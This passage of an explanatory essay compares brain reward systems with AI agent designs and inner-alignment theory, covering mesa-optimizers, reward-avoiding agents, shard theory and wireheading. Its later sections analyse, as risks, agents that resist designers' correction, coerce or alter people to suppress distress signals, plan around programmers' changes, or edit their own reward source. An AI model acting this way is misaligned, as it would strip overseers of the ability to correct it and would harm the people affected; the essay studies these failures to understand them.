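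This looks like good evidence for a conflict between two sides, but not the two that Hawkins describes. Three of the four regions linked to impatience are parts of the neocortex, which he regards as the source of our better selves. The fourth, the ventral striatum, belongs to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem. Even if McClure and colleagues were right, they would have found a conflict within the part of the brain that learns, not between cortex and brainstem.

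Their results have another explanation. People value a reward more if they can have it today, so a region that responds to value in general would be more active when a same-day reward is on offer. The researchers tried to rule this out by adjusting for the value of each option, but they assumed a constant discount of 7.5% a week. A constant rate leaves out the extra value people give to having something today, which was the point in dispute.

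In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this explanation by keeping the immediate reward at $20 and varying the larger, delayed one. They used each person's choices to calculate how much that person valued each delayed reward. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this value. A system that responded only to immediate rewards would not show this pattern, because the immediate reward never changed.

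Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, questioned the original puzzle about patience. In hyperbolic discounting, a common alternative to the β and δ formula, a reward *A* after a delay *D* is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.05 per day, $40 in 30 days is worth 40/2.5 = $16, so a person would rather have $20 now. If both rewards come 60 days later, the $20 is worth 20/4 = $5 and the $40 is worth 40/5.5, or about $7.27, so the same person should now prefer to wait. Kable and Glimcher found that people don't necessarily switch like this. People seemed to measure delay from the soonest reward on offer, not from the present. By that rule, the person still takes the $20, because the $40 still comes 30 days after it.

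*Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* (Glimcher, Kable and Louie) reported a similar problem for theories of inner conflict. Ten people each made 576 to 720 choices, and their behaviour differed significantly from what those theories predict. If people are just as impatient when both rewards are far away as when one is immediate, there is less reason to propose a separate system that becomes active only when a reward is immediate.

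Most later studies favour a shared value signal. A 2018 study, *Separate Neural Networks for Gains and Losses in Intertemporal Choice*, found that regions McClure and colleagues had linked to immediate rewards also respond to delayed ones. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* found that part of the ventral striatum was more active when adolescents chose the later reward, the opposite of what we would expect from an impatience system. They usually chose the sooner reward, so they may have waited only when the later one was especially valuable. *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network* found more activity in the striatum when people chose the sooner reward. The two striatal results are compatible if the striatum responds to how much people value what they choose, but not if it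 always promotes impatience.

*Delay discounting without decision-making* gives some support to McClure and colleagues. Its participants classified rewards as immediate or delayed without choosing between them. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum and amygdala did not differ between delays of 10 and 100 days, as if only immediacy mattered. But since the participants had no choice to make, they may have ignored the length of the delay.

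McClure and colleagues also suggested that anything that excites the limbic system, such as the sight or smell of something desirable, could make people impatient, as an immediate reward does. *Erotic cue exposure increases neural reward responses without modulating temporal discounting* tested this with predictions registered in advance. Erotic pictures increased activity in reward regions but did not make people less willing to wait for money.

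*Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, a 2024 analysis that combined many experiments, found that the regions active when people chose the sooner reward largely overlapped with those that tracked value, including the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex). No region was consistently active when people chose the later reward. These results count against a separate impatience system and give little support to a patient system that becomes active whenever someone waits.

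### Dieters and self-control

A single value signal fits Byrnes's idea of a single valence, but the first account can be adapted to fit it too. Perhaps the considered self has no value signal of its own and has to influence the shared one. Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel studied this in *Self-control in decision-making involves modulation of the vmPFC valuation system* (2009), where vmPFC stands for ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

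Researchers scanned 37 dieters who had rated 50 foods for taste and for health. The dieters then chose between each food and one they had rated as neutral on both. About half showed good self-control: they usually refused tasty but unhealthy foods and accepted healthy ones they liked less. In all the dieters, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex matched how much they wanted the food. This activity reflected both taste and health in those with good self-control, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the top and side of the prefrontal area, was more active when dieters exercised self-control.

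In successful dieters, the health of the food became part of a single value signal, and no second signal overrode it. This resembles the gym example, in which the thought of being healthy became part of the thought of going to the gym. But a defender of Hawkins could describe the same result as a rational part of the cortex correcting a greedy one. The real disagreement between the two accounts is over why the dieters cared about health, which the experiment doesn't show.

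Hare, Hakimi and Rangel (2014), in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, found something similar with money. Part of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when participants chose a delayed reward, even after the researchers adjusted for how much participants valued it. The 2024 analysis found no such region across experiments, so this result may depend on the task or on how researchers adjust for value.

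Brain stimulation gives better evidence of cause and effect. In a 2010 experiment, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. Disrupting the left side made people choose immediate rewards more often, while disrupting the right side did not. Choices between two delayed rewards stayed the same, as did people's judgements of how attractive each reward was. The unchanged judgements count against the theory that this region works by changing the value of the options. The region seems to matter mainly when a person has to turn down something available now. This result is closer than any of the other imaging and stimulation results to the ordinary idea of willpower as resistance.

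Other results fit better with the idea that attention decides the outcome. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* used magnetic stimulation on the region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and found that this region helps people wait by strengthening their focus on their own future. The wording of an offer can have a similar effect. A person who expects $40 in a month, and can swap it for $20 today, tends to be more patient than one who expects $20 today and can wait for $40. The rewards and delays are identical, so the difference must come from how people think about them, as Byrnes's account would predict. One explanation is that people think first, and in more detail, about whatever they already expect to get.

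## AI designs with a fixed reward source and a learned world model

The reward function in a computer program is code that a researcher can inspect, rewrite or leave to evolution, whereas nobody can inspect a dieter's reward function to check whether an innate drive lies behind their concern for health. AI researchers have experimented with inherited or fixed sources of reward since at least 1991, and some now expect a similar arrangement to produce human-level AI.

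### Creatures that inherit their evaluations

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman described a simulation of creatures that evolve and learn. They published few of its settings and no code, so *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt it. The creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Moving uses energy, and a creature dies when its energy or health runs out.

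Each creature has two small neural networks. The action network converts what the creature senses into a move, and the evaluation network converts the same information into a single number for how good the situation is. Creatures inherit both networks, but only the action network changes during their lives. A move becomes more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rises after it, and less likely if the evaluation falls.

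The reward is the improvement in the creature's situation, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula for bodily needs. If a creature's evaluation is 0.4 when a plant is three squares away and 0.6 when the plant is next to it, walking up to the plant earns a reward of 0.2 before the creature has eaten anything. A creature that inherited a network giving high numbers near carnivores would learn to approach them just as readily, and would probably leave fewer descendants. Evolution therefore favours evaluations from which creatures learn to survive.

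Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both evolution and learning outlived the others, but gave no statistics. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each type, stopping any population still alive after 2,000 steps. They also tried replacing the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. The table shows how many steps the average population survived.

| Type of population | Neural networks | Rules |
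|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither | 905 | not tested |

Creatures that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than neural creatures that evolved but couldn't learn. Neural creatures that both evolved and learned lasted 239 steps longer than those that only evolved, but just 61 steps longer than those that only learned, so inheriting a better evaluation network helped a little. Hardware limits forced the researchers to stop at 2,000 steps, which may have given evolution too little time to find good evaluations. Creatures that used rules instead of networks lasted 202 steps longer, so the design of the learner mattered at least as much as the source of its rewards.

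These creatures have a fixed source of reward, but they have no world model and don't learn a value function. A creature that keeps finding plants beside trees can learn to walk towards trees, but its evaluation of trees will never change.

### When the true objective is a bad reward

The creatures' evaluations were useful only because they helped the creatures survive, so an engineer might expect to do better by rewarding the real objective directly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can fail badly. They distinguish the reward function from a fitness function, which scores a whole lifetime by what the designer, or evolution, ultimately wants. The best reward function for a given agent is

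*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the history of a lifetime spent learning from the reward function *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over many lifetimes in different environments. In other words, the designer tries out many reward functions and keeps the one whose learners end up with the highest average fitness. Rewarding fitness itself is one of the options, so the best reward function can't do worse than that.

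In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on a grid of three rows and three columns. Each row is a dead-end corridor, and one corridor has a worm at its end. The bird can't see the worm until it is on the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns a world model and plans with it, but in that model, the future depends only on what the bird can sense now. After the bird finds a worm somewhere, the model predicts food there again, even though the next worm is always somewhere else. A bird with a reward of 1 for eating and 0 for everything else got stuck acting on these predictions and ate an average of 1.1 worms in its life, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random.

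The best reward function the team found had a second component, 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. This is 0 for an action it has just taken, 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago and 0.99 after a hundred steps. The team multiplied this component by 0.989 and the reward for eating by 0.147. With this reward, the bird ate 408.7 worms. It still had the same faulty model, but it kept checking corridors it hadn't visited recently.

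In another experiment, an agent with a short life lived in a larger grid with boxes in two of its corners. It had to open a box and eat immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food in the first half of the agent's life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tested usually gave a reward of -0.05 for each step the agent was hungry, but only -0.01 while a box was halfway open. The agent therefore kept opening boxes before there was any food in them, and knew the way to both by the time food appeared. Some other reward functions made it open boxes even more often, but then it didn't stop to eat.

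Both agents needed a different reward because of their limitations. A bird with a perfect model of the world could have worked out that searching leads to worms, but this bird's model couldn't represent that, so the reward had to make searching attractive. The agent with the boxes could have learned from food alone, but it would have wasted the first half of its life. *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, an earlier paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto, had already put the rewards of learning systems in an evolutionary context.

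The experiments also suggest hardwiring what stays the same across environments and leaving what varies to learning. Boxes worked the same way in every environment, so the reward function could reward opening them. Their locations varied, so the agent had to learn where they were during its life. Byrnes divides the brain into hardwired and learned parts in much the same way.

The method is harder to apply to a powerful AI. Singh and colleagues could count worms and simulate as many lifetimes as they needed. Engineers have no such count for human welfare, and they can't run thousands of powerful agents for full lifetimes to see which reward function works best. Using a substitute reward also has a drawback, because the bird now seeks novelty for its own sake and would keep doing so even with a better world model.

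### LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost

Yann LeCun outlined a complete agent of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a series of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module assigns these states a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and the actor looks for the actions with the lowest total cost.

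The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hardwired and computes how uncomfortable the agent is, or would be in a predicted state. LeCun suggests that it could include pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in human company. The trainable critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Suppose a robot's battery is low. If the robot keeps working, the intrinsic cost over the next few minutes is 1, but the critic predicts a later cost of 9 because the battery will run out. If it walks to the charger, the effort adds an intrinsic cost of 3, and the critic predicts a later cost of 2. The totals are 10 and 5, so the robot goes to the charger.

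This design closely matches Byrnes's picture of the brain. The intrinsic cost corresponds to the Steering Subsystem, the critic to the Thought Assessor for valence, and the world model to much of the cortex. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes puts in the Learning Subsystem. But LeCun also thinks fear may come from the critic's predictions. Since the amygdala is involved in learned fear, it would seem to be partly a critic on his account.

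The two designs differ more in how the hardwired part gets its information. LeCun's intrinsic cost can evaluate states that the world model predicts, which raises the interface problem again because the world model is learned and the intrinsic cost must never change. A fixed program can read a battery gauge, but it would need something like Byrnes's Thought Assessors to respond to joy in a nearby person.

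Byrnes made a related criticism in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun presents the design as a route to controllable, empathetic AI, but describes the drives that would make it so in only a few phrases. Byrnes tried to fill in the details by suggesting that people could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers could train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. He argues that this would probably fail because the AI would search for situations that the frozen network rates highly but that don't match what the raters had in mind. The human brain must contain some mechanism for kindness, but he thinks nobody knows how to code it.

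LeCun's paper could be defended as a vision statement in which every other part of the design is just as sketchy. Byrnes anticipated this defence and compared the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species, where whether the species will care about humans should not be one more detail to settle later. Another response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might address his points. It is more optimistic than Byrnes, but it doesn't defend the design as it stands.

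LeCun has argued that nobody "solves" safety for cars or turbojets, and that engineers make machines reliable by continually refining them. Byrnes agrees that training an agent, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works well today, but he expects this to stop working once agents plan well enough to foresee their programmers' changes and plan around them.

LeCun's work has concentrated on the world model. The Language Log post *AMI not AGI?* cites the June 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2 as a more technical example of his approach. V-JEPA 2 learns from video without human labels. A better version could supply the predictions in LeCun's design, but not the drives, which are the part Byrnes is worried about.

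### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, propose a different source of rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from its own experience instead of from human data. They think developers of language models have neglected much of what made reinforcement learning powerful, including exploration, value functions and world models.

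Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from "grounded" signals, meaning measurements of what happens in the world, such as profits, exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate. They think pursuing even one such signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, since achieving a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. They suggest making the reward function a neural network that selects and combines measurements according to what the user asks for, because people want AI to do many different things.

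Suppose a user asks for help getting fit. The network might start with a reward that is 70% steps walked and 30% hours slept. The agent learns to get the user walking, and the user reports being exhausted. The network then adjusts the mixture, perhaps to 40% steps and 60% sleep, and the agent learns to pursue the new reward. Learning happens at two levels, with the network adjusting the reward to please the user and the agent maximising the current reward. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning this way.

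Singh and colleagues also used two levels, with fitness in place of user satisfaction. But they restarted the learner for each new reward function and judged that function over the learner's whole lifetime. Silver and Sutton would change the reward of a single agent while it is running, and by then the agent might already have learned to pursue what the old reward encouraged. Their proposal also differs more from the brain than LeCun's does, because much of its reward function is learned.

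| Role | Byrnes's account of the brain | LeCun | Silver and Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Hardwired circuits | Fixed intrinsic cost | Learned mixture of measurements, adjusted by feedback |
| Estimate of later reward | Thought Assessor for valence | Trainable critic | Value function |
| Prediction of what will happen | Chiefly cortex | World model | World model |

Byrnes agrees with them about where AI is heading. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he disputes that adjustable rewards would let users steer such an agent reliably. He imagines a reward function with a hundred adjustable weights, one for each measurement. If every combination of weights would lead a sufficiently powerful agent to do something terrible, even a clever method of choosing between them would not help.

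Silver had discussed the problem on DeepMind's podcast, using the thought experiment about an AI that covers the world in paperclips. If people became distressed as the paperclips piled up, he said, the system would notice and change what it was optimising. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained. Byrnes replies that human distress would then be one more measurement, which the agent could reduce by controlling or altering people.

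One answer to Byrnes is that an agent would receive most of its feedback while it was still too weak to control anyone. If it tried to force a user to press the "good" button, it would fail and get negative feedback, and might learn not to try. This is a reasonable objection to the simplest version of his argument, but it depends on the agent learning that coercion is bad, rather than only that it doesn't work yet.

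### Which parts language models have

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of mostly human text. This resembles the world-model half of the two-part picture, because a large network starts out useless and learns by prediction, as Byrnes thinks the cortex does. But pretraining has no reward function, and the model's prediction of what a person would write next also serves as its behaviour.

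Byrnes points out that the brain can't turn observation into behaviour so directly. When we watch someone wave, we learn to predict sights and sounds, not commands to our own muscles. We may then copy the wave, but only if we want to. People are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

After pretraining, developers add reinforcement learning. One kind rewards answers that people rate highly. Another, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that pass an automated check, such as code that passes a set of tests. The checker is a fixed source of reward outside the learner.

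The other parts of the design are often missing. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual setup for this training is so simplified that it hardly needs reinforcement learning. That setup treats the model's situation as only the text so far. Writing a word just makes the text one word longer, so the model doesn't discover anything by acting, as a rat does when it turns left and finds out where a corridor leads. This criticism is weaker for a model that works as an agent, because a program it runs or a website it opens can produce results it didn't expect.

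### How much does imitation still contribute?

Developers now spend a great deal on RLVR, and people often credit it with LLMs' recent gains in reasoning. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes argues that most of these models' abilities still come from imitation, in which he includes both pretraining and later training on worked examples. He doesn't deny that RLVR makes models much more useful.

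One of Byrnes's arguments is that RLVR provides much less information than pretraining for the same amount of computing power. In pretraining, every token provides information about what people write. In RLVR, a model may generate thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right. Byrnes cites estimates suggesting that RLVR might provide only 0.01% of the information even if it took up half of the computing power used in training.

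He illustrates the point with invented probabilities, in which random text has a 1 in 10^100 chance of solving a problem, pretraining raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, and RLVR raises it to 90%. Measured in doublings of the chance of success, pretraining contributes log₂(10^97), or about 322, and RLVR contributes log₂(900), or about 10. RLVR turns an unreliable model into a useful one, but it starts from a model that can already sometimes solve the problem.

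Some experiments support this. In one, models without RLVR could usually solve the same problems as models with it when given up to about a thousand attempts. Another found that RLVR mostly trains models when to use reasoning methods they can already carry out, such as going back to check an assumption. Byrnes warns that these experiments are old by the standards of the field and did not use the best models.

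*ProRL* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, reports the opposite, that RLVR can lead models to solutions that were entirely absent before training. Byrnes thinks long problems could create this impression. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is 0.1^20, so it will almost certainly fail in any practical number of attempts. If RLVR raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.95^20, or about 36%. The model can then solve a problem it never solved before, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

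Byrnes also argues that RLVR hasn't transformed the models, because their written reasoning is still mostly readable. RLVR usually rewards only the answer, so nothing in it would keep the reasoning in ordinary language. If RLVR had transformed the models, he would expect their reasoning to look more like a string of random words. One reader objected that readable notes don't show how a thinker arrives at an idea. Mathematicians, for example, often describe having an insight they can't put into words, then writing it up in familiar terms. Byrnes accepted that RLVR may give a model some new ways of thinking, but said he was arguing only that it couldn't have changed the model completely.

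Another reader asked why companies would use about 20% of their computing power for RLVR if it taught models so little. The best answer in the discussion was that pretraining has diminishing returns. If the remaining error shrinks in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is computing power, ten times as much computing power reduces the error by only about 11%. RLVR also concentrates on skills customers want, while much of pretraining teaches facts that few people will ever ask about. Byrnes agreed that the amount of information doesn't measure its importance, and changed a heading that had seemed to equate the two.

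A model could get nearly all its knowledge from imitation while its goals, or its ability to work through a hard problem, come largely from RLVR. The boundary between imitation and RLVR is unclear in practice. For example, developers may have a person give a model hints until it solves a problem, then remove the hints and train the model to imitate the solution.

### Which route leads to AGI?

Byrnes also claims that humans can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that language models never will. He says he is stating this opinion without defending it, and that he finds it hard to convert into predictions. LeCun reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He said in 2025 that making language models bigger would not produce human-level AI, and advised researchers not to work on them.

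Byrnes uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, as an example of what language models lack. It learned by playing against itself, and within 72 hours it had surpassed everything that players of both games had worked out over centuries. Byrnes says language models instead absorb what humans have already worked out and add a little to it. A reader replied that Go is an unfair standard because a computer can simulate it perfectly and play millions of practice games, while most real work can't be simulated so easily and has no clear winner.

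In the same discussion, Byrnes considered some recent mathematical results by language models, mainly one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He argued that mathematicians could understand such results quickly using concepts they already had, whereas a teenager who wants to understand the most advanced number theory has to spend years acquiring new concepts. He believed the models' reasoning for some other results, such as one on the Jacobian conjecture, had not been released, so mathematicians were still puzzled about how the models had found the answer. A critic replied that important discoveries often rearrange familiar ideas, so a model might not need to add much to what it has learned from people.

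Such results show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already discovered. They are also evidence against Byrnes's claim about figuring things out, at least for anyone who thought that solving open problems required this ability. But they don't refute it, because he expects language models to do best in fields like mathematics, which has a huge human literature and answers that a computer can check. A clearer test would be whether a model working in a field where people have written little could develop a large body of new concepts that human experts would need years to learn.

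Language models may also come to resemble the designs that Byrnes, LeCun, and Silver and Sutton expect to replace them. Several of Byrnes's readers think developers will run short of new human text within a few years and rely more on reinforcement learning. One of them expects this to favour models that have a lasting internal memory and no longer reason in words. Byrnes has no firm view on whether developers will change their methods that much. If they do, the reward function will have more influence on what language models learn, and his questions about how to write one will apply to these models too.

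## How learned goals come apart from the reward signal

A reward function produces a number that changes the learner, but it doesn't specify what goals the learner will end up with. The rat that found cheese in compartment C came to value C, and will now plan ways of getting there. Its plans are about a place and a food. The rat has no concept of a reward signal, and its training doesn't require one. A planner that learns from reward may therefore end up with goals other than reward, and engineers who write a good reward function could still get an agent with the wrong goals.

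In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx presents this as a puzzle about people. In theories of human agency, reward is supposed to play two roles. It is a signal, simple enough to be innate, that updates what we have learned, and it is also what we are ultimately trying to achieve. A burst of activity when sugar reaches the tongue could play the first role, but hardly anyone would say it is their ultimate goal.

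### Evolution's criterion and the brain's rewards

Contraception is a popular example of a learner not doing what it was trained to do. Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave descendants, yet many people use contraception to avoid having any. The example is sound, but it compares a person's behaviour with the criterion that shaped the human genome, rather than comparing the person's desires with the reward function in their own brain.

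That reward function includes things like sex and affection, but not the number of one's descendants. A couple using contraception still gets those rewards, so their behaviour departs from what evolution selected for but not from what their innate drives reward. By contrast, someone who refuses to try heroin is avoiding something their reward function would strongly reward and train them to want, and refusing probably benefits their descendants.

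Evolution changes genomes over many generations and never adjusts a living brain, whereas innate rewards continually adjust one brain while it is thinking and acting. What can go wrong in an AI project depends on which of these processes it resembles.

### Mesa-optimizers and steered optimizers

The standard vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, but its designer was. Ordinary training is an optimizer, because it searches for a neural network that scores well. If the network it finds also searches through plans in this way, the network is an optimizer too. The paper calls the training process the base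 optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

The base optimizer and the mesa-optimizer each have their own objective, and the programmers write only the base optimizer's. The outer alignment problem is to make the base optimizer's objective match what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-optimizer's objective match the base optimizer's. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score will be the same either way. The difference appears only in a building with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. In this scheme, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers.

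In 2020, Byrnes described another arrangement, the steered optimizer. Here the programmers write the planner, including the code for learning a world model and choosing actions. A second component monitors the planner as it runs and sends it rewards. The world model starts out empty, so the programmers can't write the goal into the code. Instead, the rewards have to attach a desire to a concept after the planner has learned it. Inner misalignment in this arrangement is a mismatch between what the agent currently wants and the formula that computes its rewards.

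| | Mesa-optimizer | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the planner | Training happens to find it | Programmers write it |
| Training | Run a network, score it, adjust it, and repeat perhaps millions of times | Send rewards to one agent as it runs, perhaps for a single "lifetime" |
| Source of its goals | Built into the network that training finds | Formed and revised in response to rewards |
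| What programmers understand | Very little at any stage | The initial algorithm, but less and less of what it learns |

The human brain fits both columns, because evolution searched for the whole design and the Steering Subsystem steers the learner inside the brain. Byrnes has since argued that evolution is a poor analogy for how people will build AGI. Brain-like AGI, as he defines it, belongs in the second column.

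Readers of Byrnes's work pointed out a confusing shift between the engineer's perspective and the learner's. An engineer wants the reward function to determine what the agent wants, but when we think about our own brains, we take the learner's perspective. Byrnes is delighted when a new food gives him a new desire, but he would be reluctant to read nihilistic philosophers if he thought they would stop him caring about the future. An engineer who had designed him to become a nihilist would call that reluctance a failure of inner alignment.

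### An agent that avoids a reward

Suppose an agent has ten days and can spend each one on activity A, which it knows well, or activity B, which it has never tried. It has learned to value a day of A at 5, and it values a day of B at 0. The reward function would give 5 for a day of A and 20 for a day of B, and the agent's world model can predict this.

The agent also predicts how B would change its values. If each correction closes half the gap between the old value and the reward, one day of B would raise the value it assigns to B to 0 + 0.5 × (20 − 0) = 10. The agent would then prefer B to A and spend the other nine days on B.

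| Plan | Total by the agent's current values | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spend all ten days on A | 50 | 50 |
| Try B, then do whatever seems best | 0 | 200 |

The agent compares the plans by its current values. It wants only A and has no desire for reward, so it avoids B and misses 150 units of reward, even though it isn't mistaken about the reward.

This result depends on foresight. An agent that couldn't predict the change in its own values would expect to return to A after a day, and would give the second plan a total of 45. If it also had a curiosity bonus of 6 for trying something new, the total would be 51, so it would try B and then not go back to A. For the agent with foresight, the same bonus raises the total only from 0 to 6.

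Some people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes for this reason, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". He knows that nicotine is rewarding, but for him this is a fact in a world model, like the fact that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. Learning a fact can change what a person does without by itself creating a new desire.

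The example leaves out one way the brain can become attracted to something it hasn't tried. In Byrnes's model, a vivid prediction of pleasure can lead the hardwired circuits to override the learned valence, so a good description of a drug might make it attractive before the first dose. If the example included this effect, the agent's value for B would start above 0, and the agent would try B if that value were high enough.

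Whether the agent's avoidance of B is good or bad depends on what the designers wanted, though its reasoning is the same either way. If B is a loophole in the reward function, the agent is protecting a good goal from corruption. If B is the real task and the agent came to like A through some accident of early training, the avoidance prevents the designers from correcting the agent.

### Does training produce a desire for reward?

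Turner gives a more general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce one, because reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it, and few of these are about reward. For example, someone who enjoys a pizza with friends was probably thinking beforehand that the friends would be fun and the shop was close, and the pleasure makes those thoughts more likely next time.

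In his main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. This strengthens the robot's habits of noticing and picking up rubbish. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It can predict that this would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. That is a bad result by its current values, just as trying B was for the agent above.

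Textbooks contain proofs that certain learning methods eventually maximise reward, but the proofs require the learner to cover every situation, and a real agent that tried every possible action would soon die. Turner argues that, if the proofs applied to people, a learning algorithm could force someone to become a drug addict. One method the proofs cover keeps a table of every possible situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to its neighbours, as happened along the rat's corridor. If a drug on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, its value will eventually be passed back to the learner's living room, and the learner will set off to get it.

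Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it equally favours agents that pursue anything that reliably accompanies the reward, such as a clean floor. So we can't tell from selection alone whether an agent will care about the reward itself or something that accompanies it.

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free methods such as REINFORCE. This limitation is serious here because brain-like AGI would be model-based. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern disagrees with Turner and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Another objection is that model-free training could produce a network that has learned to plan towards reward internally.

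In the A and B example, the agent avoided B because it judged imagined futures by its learned values. A planner that instead applied the reward function to each imagined future would calculate 200 units of reward for the second plan and choose B without having tried it. LeCun's design works partly like this, because its fixed cost module evaluates predicted states. In Byrnes's model, the brain mostly judges imagined futures by learned values, with overrides as a partial exception. Turner's conclusion is therefore persuasive for some agent designs, but it doesn't hold for every reinforcement learning agent.

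### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this view of reward into shard theory, an account of how human values form. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced it as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers an innate reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this produces a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts.

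A person would have many shards, and a decision would reflect whichever ones the situation activates. Someone might care a great deal about friendship at a party and hardly think of it at work. As in Byrnes's account, complicated desires grow out of fairly simple innate rewards, but there is more emphasis on how many desires there are and how much they depend on context, and less on particular hardwired circuits. One reader who accepted much of the theory objected that it neglects culture. In this reader's view, people learn most of their values through language, as ideas that others have already worked out, and innate drives only anchor them. Such values would be less closely tied to an individual's own history of rewards than the example of the smiling friend suggests.

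### Tampering with the source of reward

Wireheading means increasing one's reward by interfering with whatever produces it, for example by running a wire into the brain's reward circuits. It would be the ideal plan for an agent that wanted only reward. Byrnes has suggested that a person whose desires perfectly matched their innate rewards would be a kind of hedonist, and he doesn't want an AGI like that. Perfect inner alignment, in this literal sense, could therefore be dangerous.

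Turner thinks most agents would refuse to wirehead, because people who care about their dogs, for example, don't want to become people who care only about a signal. He describes two ways it could still happen. If someone already thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" before eating, the pleasure will strengthen that thought, and they may gradually come to value reward for its own sake. An inexperienced agent might also press its own reward button by chance and get hooked. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict the consequences, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. He also admits that many people would give up the pizza before the pleasure of eating it, which suggests that people value reward to some extent.

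In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes considers whether an agent might instead make itself believe that it had succeeded. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loves the moon would not make themselves believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to the ceiling. They would judge that plan by their current values, and it would not save the real moon. A reader replied that people deceive themselves all the time, but they usually don't choose to, so this is weaker evidence about what a planner would deliberately do to itself.

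An agent might therefore want to alter its own Steering Subsystem for opposite reasons. One that likes reward might want to turn the signal up, while one that loves A might want to switch it off so that it could never learn to prefer B. The hardwired circuits would not prevent either change. People have few ways to do this, although Byrnes thinks nearly every "productivity hack" is an attempt to manipulate one's own future rewards. An AGI that could edit its own code could make such changes much more easily than a person could through brain surgery.

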